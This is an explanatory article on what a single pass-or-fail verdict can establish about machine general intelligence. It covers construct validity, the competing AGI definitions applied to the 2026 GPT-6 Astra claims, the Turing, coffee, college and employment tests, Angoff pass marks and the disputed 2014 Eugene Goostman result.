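# Pass-or-fail tests of general intelligence: what one verdict can and cannot establish

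## The parts of a pass-or-fail verdict

A pass-or-fail test of general intelligence reduces a system's performance on a set of tasks to a single verdict on whether the system has general intelligence. General intelligence means, roughly, the broad range of ability that people have, rather than skill at one kind of problem. Researchers call a machine that has it an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Proposed tests date back to 1950 and include a guessing game over a teleprinter, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, earning a university degree and doing paid jobs. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that none of them has won general acceptance.

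A *verdict* is a yes-or-no statement about whether a candidate has reached a certain level of ability, called the *capability threshold*. To reach a verdict, someone has to define the ability, choose tasks that require it, fix the conditions under which a candidate attempts them, score the attempt, and set a *pass mark*, which is the lowest score that passes. Someone then has to infer from "passed this test" that the candidate "has the capability". A driving test involves all of these steps, and most people already have a sense of how one can go wrong, so the example here is a driving test with invented figures.

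| Step | In a driving test | How an error gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Can drive safely without supervision" | People mean different things by it: town traffic only, or ice and motorways as well |
| Tasks | A route with junctions, a roundabout and some parking | The route omits something that matters, or demands something that does not |
| Conditions | Forty minutes in daylight, with an examiner in the car | The conditions help or hinder the candidate in ways that ordinary driving does not |
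| Score | A hundred points, less deductions for faults | Luck with the traffic; a strict or a lenient examiner |
| Pass mark | Eighty points | A low mark lets bad drivers through; a high one holds good drivers back |
| Inference | "She passed, so she can drive" | The candidate earned the score in some other way than by driving well, for instance by learning the route by heart |

### Validity, reliability and the two kinds of error

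Safe driving is the *construct* here, the ability that the examiners want to measure but cannot observe directly. They see only one drive. *Validity* is how well the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct, and *reliability* is how consistently the test gives the same result when a candidate repeats it. A test can easily be reliable without being valid. A test of parking in an empty yard would probably be very reliable, since nothing in the yard changes from one day to the next, but it would give an examiner almost no evidence of whether the candidate can drive safely on a motorway.

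A *false pass* is a pass by a candidate who lacks the capability, such as a beginner who happens to meet no other traffic. A *false fail* is a fail by a candidate who has it, such as a good driver who struggles with an unfamiliar clutch. Moving the pass mark reduces one error but increases the other. An examiner who demands ninety-five points instead of eighty will fail more beginners but also more good drivers, while the capability threshold stays the same. To reduce both errors at once, the examiner has to improve the tasks, the conditions or the scoring.

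The definition of the ability being tested differs from the other parts of a verdict because a pass can be false only relative to a stated definition. If nobody has said whether "can drive" covers ice and motorways, two people can watch the same flawless drive, disagree about the verdict, and each be right by their own definition.

Tests of AI systems have the same parts. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) for language models and treated each one as a chain: a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The review found weaknesses throughout the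 chain. About a fifth of the benchmarks did not define what they measured, and 47.8% of the definitions given were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are rough, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 would be perfect).

The same review gives examples of tasks that mislead in each direction. Problems in the AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on them does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. If the construct includes arithmetic, the result can be a false pass. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, so a model can solve a problem and still fail because it gets the format wrong.

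*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts, from the philosophy of psychology, of what it takes to show that a score measures a construct as broad as general intelligence. For Borsboom, the construct must exist in the test-taker and cause the score. Messick and Kane ask for evidence that justifies the particular way people interpret and use the score. For Cronbach and Meehl (1955), a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of other abilities, and a test is valid if its scores correlate with scores on other tests as the network predicts. Freiesleben prefers this last account for language models, largely because the evidence that something inside a model corresponds to reasoning in general is still fragmentary.

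A single pass is weak evidence on any of these accounts, because one success on one task cannot show a pattern of correlations or establish what caused the success. Freiesleben adds that psychologists consider it bad practice to design a test for a complex ability directly, without first identifying the narrower tasks that make it up, because such a test is likely to miss parts of the ability. Most classic tests of general intelligence are designed in this direct way.

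Machines differ most from learner drivers at the final inference, which researchers often skip. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers report benchmark results as if these were general capabilities. Skipping the inference is often harmless with people. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that the designers of human tests assume test-takers share the basic features of human intelligence. A driving examiner does not check whether a candidate who parks well also understands that pedestrians do not want to be hit, but would have to check this with a machine.

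The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) gives two cases in which the inference went wrong or easily could have. A researcher in the 1960s might well have taken a driverless car as a sign that AGI had arrived, but Google built one with the help of precise advance maps of almost every road in the country. In 1958, Newell and his co-authors wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". IBM's Deep Blue later beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but Adams, Arel and colleagues point out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) that it could not readily apply that skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming. Deep Blue did play chess at that level, but people had been wrong about what this would prove.

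### Four classic proposals

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaces the question "Can machines think?" with a game, rather than starting from a definition. Turing thought the question too meaningless to deserve discussion. The game is played by a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C), who sits in another room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to work out which is the man and which is the woman. C asks questions and receives typewritten answers, so that voices don't reveal who is answering. A tries to make C choose wrongly. B tries to help C, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because A can type the same thing. A machine then takes A's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as when a man and a woman play.

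That amounts to an unusual pass mark, since it compares two error rates instead of setting a fixed score. Turing said one could use several interrogators and compile statistics, but he did not say how many interrogators, who they should be, how long they should have or how close the two rates must be. The often-quoted 70 per cent comes from a prediction in the paper, not from the rules. Some pages later, he has a man play B, originally a woman, which seems to change the test from passing for a woman to passing for a human being.

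Results depend on who the judges are, according to *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). Judges have mistaken clearly unintelligent programs for people, and at least once they mistook a person for a machine because, one of them explained, no human being would know that much about Shakespeare. Results also depend on the set-up. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) reports that AI may easily deceive people in a simple version of the test, but that a more comprehensive and structured version exposes its limitations. Finally, results depend on the pass mark. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) cites an experiment by Jones and Bergen in which interrogators took a system for a human 54% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. The system passed if the mark is chance, but failed if the mark is the experiment's human threshold of 67%.

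The most obvious way to get a false fail is for a machine to think, but so differently from a human that it loses the game. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play well anyway. His reply defends the value of a pass but leaves a fail with very little meaning. *Learning to Play* (2026) similarly argues that some human behaviour is unintelligent, some intelligent behaviour is inhuman, and the game discourages a machine from showing inhuman intelligence. In Turing's own sample dialogue, the witness takes about thirty seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets a total that is wrong by a hundred.

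The Loebner Prize, a contest that ran from 1990 to 2020, offered money for winning the imitation game but did not complete the rules. MIRI expected that a program would win the $100,000 award if it fooled half the judges over thirty minutes of free conversation and also interpreted audio-visual input. The exact conditions were to be set only after a program had won a lesser prize of $25,000. No system had passed by the time the contest ended.

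The coffee test comes from a 2007 interview in which Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, doubted that any robot would ever be able to enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee. Adams and colleagues turned this into a procedure. The robot starts at the door of a typical house or apartment, whose occupant has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots. It knocks, explains itself, enters when invited, finds the kitchen and the supplies, makes coffee to the occupant's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

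The test describes its tasks and conditions fairly fully but sets no pass mark. It does not fix how many homes the robot must visit, how long it has, or how many failures it is allowed. In the same article, Adams and colleagues estimate that a ten-year-old with a week's practice could manage in the vast majority of homes, which suggests that requiring a perfect record would be too strict. They also think the test is extremely hard to cheat, because no team could script the movements for every kitchen and would have to build a robot that learns. This is a decent argument for this chore and similar ones. However, McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, holds that success at a common human task of this sort would indicate intelligence but not necessarily general intelligence. A system without a body would fail the test however well it reasons, and whether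 that is a false fail depends on whether the definition of general intelligence includes physical skills.

Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote the coffee procedure, also proposed the robot college student test. As MIRI quotes him, he would accept that an AGI exists when a robot can enrol in a human university, "take classes in the same way as humans", and get its degree. An advantage of this test is that the university, which already has examiners and regulations, would do the scoring and set the pass mark. But the quoted test doesn't specify the university or the subject, and the phrase about taking classes is its only description of the test conditions. That phrase could mean sitting in a lecture hall, or only having no better access to the textbook than other students do. The examiners also set their standards for people, so Davis's warning applies in full.

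Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a more demanding test. In a 2005 article, which Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes at length, he suggested replacing the Turing test with an employment test, which AI programs pass if they can perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform. His sample list includes financial examiner, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. He answered colleagues who would call this far too difficult by asking what they thought human-level AI meant. The reply has some force, because the jobs come close to defining human-level AI. The final inference is therefore smaller than in the other three proposals, where one task stands in for a wide ability.

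The employment test lacks a rule for turning results on many jobs into one verdict. Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably, so someone has to choose a cut-off before any system can pass. In the passage that Adams and colleagues quote, he says "most" of the tasks that people do for pay. "Acceptably" is also undefined. According to MIRI, he later counted jobs that machines were capable of automating, whether or not anyone had automated them, so a judge would have to assess potential. MIRI proposed a fixed list of jobs with a vocational exam for each, but conceded that probably no single human could pass them all. Nilsson's wording also leaves open whether one system must do everything. He argued for general-purpose systems that learn, but the plural "AI programs" would also allow a separate program for every job.

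### Why people want a single verdict

McPherson reviewed a number of such tests, including the practical tasks and Nilsson's, and judged that none defined its environment and rules unambiguously. People still have reasons for proposing them, and continue to do so.

A verdict is easy to repeat because it is short and needs no chart. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said "AGI has arrived". It is just as easy to state a verdict without most of the steps needed to reach it. The AGI Society pointed out that Huang had specified no definition, test or evidentiary threshold.

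A verdict can also settle a bet. Two people who disagree about whether Wozniak's robot will exist by 2030 can bet on it only if they agree beforehand on what will count, and one of them must eventually get the stake. Prize funds like Loebner's also need criteria set beforehand and a definite decision on whether to pay.

Some decisions also have only two options. A licensing authority may have the examiner's full sheet of deductions, but it must either grant the licence or refuse it. A contract or safety rule that depends on general intelligence also needs a cutoff, even if the evidence comes on a scale, because on any given day a duty either applies or does not. How carefully the cutoff must be chosen depends on its use. Two bettors can use a fairly arbitrary pass mark if both accepted it in advance. A licensing authority has to be more careful, because every false pass puts another unsafe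 driver on the road.

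## How the definition decides the verdict

In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The two questions sound alike, but the answers are 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers revised, explains that full automation also requires employers to put the machines to work. Rewording a single definition can move an estimate by another ten to fifteen years.

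These are forecasts, but verdicts on existing systems vary for the same reason. A system can meet one definition of AGI and fall well short of another, and evidence that bears directly on one definition may be nearly irrelevant to the other.

### Four definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Showing that a system meets this definition would require comparing it with workers, job by job, while it runs with little supervision, and then checking whether the jobs it does better make up most of the economy's valuable work. Exam scores would count only as far as they predict job performance. The charter doesn't specify whether the system has to beat an average worker or a good one, or whether "most" refers to hours, wages or the number of occupations. Physical work presumably counts, since people pay for roofing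 and dishwashing. The plural "systems", like Nilsson's "AI programs", leaves open whether one system must do all these jobs or a separate system could do each.

OpenAI has not kept to this wording from its charter, which dates from 2018 according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). By 2024, OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or autonomy. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates the company's mission to make AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term.

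*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines AGI by learning rather than output, as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Under this definition, what a system already knows is no evidence either way, so a test has to use tasks that are new to the system and record how much practice it needs. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, in which the player has to explore, guess the goal and plan. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions taken by those who completed each level. A system that needs fewer actions has learned from less experience, though it may have used far more money or electricity. Because the definition requires the ability to learn any skill a person can, a single skill that people pick up easily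 and the system cannot would be enough to rule it out, but no finite set of games can show that the system could learn them all.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count a system as AGI if its abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". They divide cognition into ten areas taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. The relevant evidence is therefore performance in all ten areas on the sort of tests that psychologists give to people. Data on jobs and profits don't count, and neither do motor skills.

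This standard is easier to meet than the charter's in one respect, since a well-educated adult need not be able to do most jobs. It is harder in another, because a model with a weakness fails to match the adult even if an employer could work around it. GPT-5, for example, scored 57% overall but zero for storing new long-term memories, a weakness an employer might get round by keeping good notes for the model.

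Finally, many people just say "human-level". Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, objects that this phrase doesn't specify which human, which tasks, how to combine the results, or what time and tools are allowed. He calls it a sociological comparison rather than a definition. Almost any evidence can count under this usage. One person may call a system human-level because its conversation passes for human, and another because it wins a gold medal at a mathematical olympiad.

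### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the launch its president, Greg Brockman, said people looking back in a few years would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model", as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. He added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." OpenAI's launch posts listed benchmark results and did not use the term AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled.

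Jensen Huang's "AGI has arrived" followed on 6 September. In March, on Lex Fridman's podcast, he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that his September post did not mention this benchmark. Gil Luria, a technology analyst she interviewed, said that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that the idea remains hypothetical until somebody sees one.

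Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims like this, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang plainly did. *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold the chips that trained Astra and put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, but it also says that none of this makes the claim false. The incentive is a good reason to ask for the evidence, but the claim still has to be judged on that evidence.

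Marcus also pointed to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had proposed earlier. They counted success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Roytburg presents the list as a way of making the well-educated adult concrete, but one task is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do. A system could match the adult whom Hendrycks and colleagues describe and still do badly on the list. Marcus endorsed both standards, so the same system could pass one and fail the other.

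ARC Prize had the most direct evidence and made the most cautious statement. It found that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. It still declined to call Astra AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was not there yet. ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated that this is because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the outside world often lacks. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with ARC Prize's standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own features for managing context.

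The AGI Society instead compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. The comparison relies on earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine must originate something that its designers cannot explain from its design. The society also warns against crediting Astra with another system's work. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of a famous open problem in mathematics. A more capable internal model had generated the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. If a definition requires one general system, the proof is not evidence that Astra can do such mathematics. The charter refers to "systems" in the plural, so both models could perhaps count under its definition.

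Live Science reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business tasks, and ranked below its predecessor on workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Neither result on economic work shows how Astra compares with the people who do this work now.

| Definition | Evidence on Astra in September 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | 41.4% on AutomationBench; a fall in rank on workplace tasks; no comparison with workers across the economy | None, though these results lean towards no |
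| Acquires any skill a human can, as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, all in closed games | None; ARC Prize makes no claim |
| Matches a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Scores published in 2025 for GPT-4 and GPT-5 only | None for Astra; no for GPT-5 |
| Can create a billion-dollar company (Huang in March) | No example yet | None |
| "Human-level", with no human specified | Almost any result | Yes or no, depending on the human |

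Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, did a similar exercise with evidence from 2024 and 2025. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim, but those based on psychological tests, learning efficiency or a ladder of capability levels did not. Economic definitions left the claim undecided because there was not enough evidence about machines replacing labour. As he acknowledges, he selected and scored the definitions by himself, so another reader might score some of them differently.

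### The argument that general intelligence is already here

The fullest case for a "yes" predates Astra. In February 2026 *Nature* published "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego. Erika Johnson explained their reasoning in an article for the university.

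They start from how we judge people. We credit an individual with general intelligence because she can do many kinds of thing (breadth) and do them well rather than superficially (depth). We do so even though she makes mistakes, has no idea how to do most specialist work and will probably never make a revolutionary discovery. So general intelligence cannot require perfection, universal mastery or superhuman ability. It cannot require a human-like brain, since the brain is just one form that cognition can take. It cannot require a body either, since Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Speed, efficiency and profitability may result from intelligence but do not define it.

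The paper then sorts the remaining evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The paper argues that current language models already meet the first two tiers and that few people meet the third. Models do make things up, but people also have false memories and biases. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

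The argument in *Nature* is better than its title suggests. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to name a requirement that the models fail and ordinary people pass. Hendrycks and colleagues name one that GPT-5 fails, which is the ability to remember on Tuesday what was learned on Monday. The *Nature* article objects that industry leaders demand "instant learning", which is more than we ask of people, but almost everyone has a lasting memory.

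Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that the comment reaches its verdict by replacing this with success on benchmarks. They describe the older meaning as broadly stable for many years. That is questionable because, as Aguilera Briones notes, a survey two decades ago had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. They are more convincing when they say that good results on familiar tests are poor evidence of how a system copes with unfamiliar conditions. Some of their other evidence, such as the small share of firms that report meaningful returns from AI, is relevant to the charter's definition but has little relevance to the comment's.

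They also argue that the same behaviour can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, including ones they hadn't seen before, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason abstractly. In a more recent comparison, language models often agreed with human judges about the reliability of news sources, but gave confident answers where the evidence was thin and the people were more cautious. Both examples are good reasons to test more widely, but weaker reasons to distrust behaviour altogether, because further behaviour, in the doubtful cases, revealed the difference between the models and the judges.

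In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) rejects behavioural evidence more thoroughly. He argues that intelligence is our only explanation for what people do, because we have no full account of how human minds work. In his view, statistical prediction of tokens (fragments of text) is already enough to explain what a language model does, so establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain. Vannacci says that AGI remains possible in principle, but it is hard to see how any program could meet this condition, since a program always does what its mechanism makes it do. People might fail it too if neuroscientists ever fully explained the human mind.

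Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the dispute to functionalism, the theory that something is a mind because of what it does rather than what it is made of. A reader who rejects functionalism can accept every test result in the comment but not its conclusion. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, object to comparisons with a single person, because human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. That may well be true of human intelligence, but as a standard for AGI it would require one machine to do what no individual human can do alone. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and finds the question itself more troublesome than the answer. The slip is easy to make, and it matters because a reader who knows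 OpenAI's charter will take "AGI" as a claim about most of the world's work.

### Whether more data could settle it

The philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts "essentially contested" if competent people will always dispute their correct use, because using them means both describing a thing and judging its value. Aguilera Briones argues that general intelligence has several of the features Gallie listed: it is a term of praise, it has many parts, new cases can change how people use it, and the rival parties know they are rivals. He predicts that evidence about capabilities will not end the dispute by itself.

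He leaves open whether general intelligence meets another of Gallie's conditions, that the rivals recognise a shared example of the concept. The sources here suggest that it does. Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing example of general intelligence, the *Nature* paper treats them as the paradigm case, and Vannacci says that we get the concept from them. The rivals disagree about which features of the example matter, much as one would expect from Gallie's account.

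September 2026 also fits the prediction reasonably well, since Huang and ARC Prize drew different conclusions from the same published scores. However, Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often disagree about timelines and risk even when the definition is held constant. Their finding concerns forecasts, which involve added uncertainty about the future, but it shows that some of the argument about AGI is about facts rather than definitions.

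More data can also settle a lot once a definition is fixed. If Hendrycks and colleagues gave Astra their tests, the results would show whether it matches the adult in their definition, whatever Huang thinks AGI means. Data could even lead to the same verdict under every definition. A pocket calculator fails all of them, and a single system that learned every human skill as quickly as people do, remembered what it learned and did most jobs better would pass all of those in the table. The definitions disagree only about systems between these extremes, which include current models. The strong claim, that no amount of capability data could ever settle the matter, seems right only for the few people who would reject even the second system, as Vannacci might if its mechanism were known.

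### General over which tasks

Majumdar argues that a system can be general only relative to a chosen collection of tasks. He writes the statement to be judged as AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, Π, *B*), where *A* is the system, *T* the set of admissible tasks, *μ* the distribution that gives each task its weight, Π the measure of performance, and *B* the budget of computing, memory, time, practice and tools. One natural measure of generality is the average score over tasks drawn from *μ*. Without *μ*, he argues, the claim that *A* is AGI is undefined rather than false.

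The same system can pass or fail depending on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose a system scores 0.95 on short office tasks and 0.40 on projects that last for weeks, and the pass mark is an average of 0.80. If short tasks make up 90% of the distribution, the average is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895, and the system passes. If they make up half, the average is 0.675, and it fails.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI will tend to have this sort of uneven ability, with superhuman capacities in some domains and subhuman performance in others. By contrast, a system that scored 0.85 on every task would pass under any distribution over those tasks, so generality need not depend on the choice of *μ* once the set of tasks is fixed, though it would still depend on which tasks are in the set.

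Majumdar argues that a definition requiring success at every possible task would include problems that no algorithm can solve, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop running. If we exclude those problems, the definition depends on which tasks remain. ARC Prize's wording handles this fairly well, because "any skill a human can" acquire limits the tasks to those that at least one kind of mind has managed.

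Majumdar also claims to prove that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can destroy a system's generality. A small change in the task weights alone can do this only to a system that scores near the pass mark. When scores run from 0 to 1, moving one hundredth of the weight changes the average by at most one hundredth, so the system with 0.895 would still pass after any shift of up to nine hundredths. Small changes to the tasks themselves are more dangerous, because a paraphrase or a little noise may make a system fail even if it passed on the original wording by a wide margin. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical studies in which models became unstable after such minor changes. Experiments are needed to show how common these failures are, and the answer may differ between models.

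The word "general" is still useful even though its meaning depends on the choice of tasks. "Safe driver" also means little until someone specifies the roads, so licensing authorities specify them. Three of the four definitions also limit the choice of tasks. The charter takes its tasks from the economy, Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten areas a tenth of the weight, and ARC Prize includes only skills that people can learn, though it doesn't say how much each skill should weigh. The fourth definition, "human-level", leaves the choice to whoever uses the term.

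## Setting the pass mark

Even with a precise definition and an agreed set of tasks, examiners still have to choose a pass mark. They can compare the candidate with people who took the same test, or they can work out what a barely adequate candidate would score. The two methods can easily produce different marks for the same test. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) allows either. On its ladder of levels leading to AGI, a system covers a family of tasks if its average quality on those tasks reaches a threshold, which can be a percentile against vetted baselines or a fixed figure.

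### Comparing a system with people

A pass mark described as "human-level" isn't a specific score until someone decides which humans to compare the system with. Suppose that people's scores on a test follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, so that about two-thirds of people score between 50 and 70. The median is then 60, and the top tenth starts at about 73. A system that scores 70 does better than 84% of people, but it passes only if the mark is set at the median. If the standard deviation were 3, the top tenth would start at about 64, and the same system would pass at either mark. The average human score alone is therefore little help in judging how unusual a system's score is.

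"Better than the best human" is even less definite, because the best score depends on how many people took the test. On the first of those curves, the best of ten people would score about 75 on average, and the best of a thousand about 92. Choosing specialists for each subject raises the mark further, possibly beyond what any one person could reach, as with MIRI's list of vocational exams.

The pass mark also depends on which people are left out of the comparison. ARC Prize's human baseline excludes players who gave up on a level, so a system has to match a typical successful player, who may be rather better than a typical player.

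The human score also depends on whether the people were trying. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) recruited players through social media and gave them no incentive. Some of the human witnesses pretended to be machines for fun. Jones and Bergen concluded that the results might understate how well people do and overstate how well the models do. Loss of interest doesn't lower a model's score, so a fair comparison needs people with a reason to do well, such as a payment that depends on their score.

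OpenAI's charter, ARC Prize and Hendrycks and colleagues all define AGI by reference to humans, so a pass mark for any of these definitions has to involve a human comparison somewhere. Some researchers would rather not measure AI against people. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) summarises an article in *Science* arguing that the old focus on human-like intelligence still shapes discussions of AGI, years after researchers largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark. This is a reasonable complaint about AI research in general, but it does not help someone who has to apply an existing definition.

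### Describing a barely adequate candidate

Professional licensing boards often set marks by a method named after William Angoff, an American testing specialist who described it in a 1971 handbook chapter. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The board assembles a panel of judges who know the subject and the kind of people who take the test.
2. The judges agree on a description of a borderline candidate, who has just enough ability to deserve a pass.
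3. Each judge goes through the test and estimates, for every item, the chance that this candidate would get it right. It can help to picture a hundred such candidates and guess how many would succeed.
4. Each judge adds up the chances. The average of the judges' totals is the pass mark.

Suppose a test has four items and a judge gives the borderline candidate chances of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 of getting them right. This judge's mark is the total, 2.6 out of 4, which is the score such a candidate would get on average. A second judge who expects less of the borderline candidate might give chances of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, for a total of 2.0. The panel's mark would then be the average of the two, 2.3. Whether the mark is 2.6 or 2.3, a candidate needs three right answers to pass, because each item is scored as either right or wrong.

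Panels usually discuss their estimates and revise them, often after seeing how real candidates did on each item. The estimates are still hard to make. In 1993 a US National Academy of Education panel examined the marks for a national programme of school tests and concluded that judges could hardly be expected to make such estimates. Other specialists disagreed, and the method remains common.

The second and third steps are much harder with a machine. A driving examiner has sat beside many learners who only just deserved to pass, but nobody has seen a machine that everyone agrees is only just generally intelligent, so the judges would probably picture a rather weak human instead.

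That would mislead them, because people who are good at one task tend to be good at others. A judge who knows that a person can manage the third item can roughly predict how that person will do on the fourth. A machine's abilities can be much more uneven. A machine with chances of 1.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1 on the four items above would also average 2.6, but the judges might well disagree about whether it is borderline, hopeless or good enough. The answer depends on how much the fourth item matters, which an average does not show.

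The judges could avoid the problem by picturing a specific sort of person, such as the well-educated adult in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but it would be simpler to give the test to some well-educated adults.

### How a prediction became a pass mark

The best-known pass mark in the field comes from a prediction rather than from either method. Turing wrote in 1950 that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. He presented this as a belief, and added that conjectures do no harm if the writer keeps them apart from proved facts. A machine that only just fulfilled the prediction would still lose about 70 per cent of its games, compared with 50 per cent if the interrogator tossed a coin.

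Two years later, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing predicted that a machine would need at least 100 years to pass his test. He probably saw the 70 per cent figure as a stage that machines would reach well before passing, though he may instead have become more pessimistic.

The same encyclopedia describes three ways people have scored the game. One uses the figures in the prediction. Another requires the machine to do better than chance at convincing the interrogator that it is the human. The third, from Turing's opening pages, compares how often interrogators are wrong about the machine with how often they are wrong in the game with a man and a woman. These methods can easily conflict. If interrogators misidentified the man and woman in 20% of games, a machine that fooled them in 25% would pass by Turing's comparison and fail by the other two. An article in The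 Conversation treats the details of the prediction as conditions for passing.

Kevin Warwick, who organised a series of these contests, also read the prediction this way. At his 2008 contest, the goal was already to fool 30 per cent of the judges (Strickland, 2008, *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short*). None of the five programs managed it.

In June 2014 Warwick and Huma Shah held another contest, at the Royal Society in London. Each of thirty judges tested all five programs, questioning each one for five minutes side by side with a different hidden person. Judges could label each hidden witness "human", "machine" or "unsure". Ten of the thirty judges, or 33%, failed to identify Eugene Goostman, a program that played a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, as a machine. In the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history*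 (2014), Warwick said the organisers were proud to declare that a machine had passed Turing's test for the first time.

The announcement said that a machine passed if it was "mistaken for a human more than 30% of the time", and that Eugene had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. But the organisers' own paper, *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015), counts a judge as fooled if he or she failed to identify Eugene as a machine, which includes judges who were unsure. Its comments on the ten conversations counted this way mention at least two unsure judges. So at most eight of the thirty judges, or 27%, said that Eugene was human, and Eugene failed under the announced rule.

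Warwick and Shah also give a more generous count, in which a judge is right only if they identify both the program and the person. By that count, thirteen of the thirty judges were wrong, or 43%. Warwick and Shah prefer 33% and call it the stricter approach, but they do not consider leaving out the unsure judges, which would have been stricter still.

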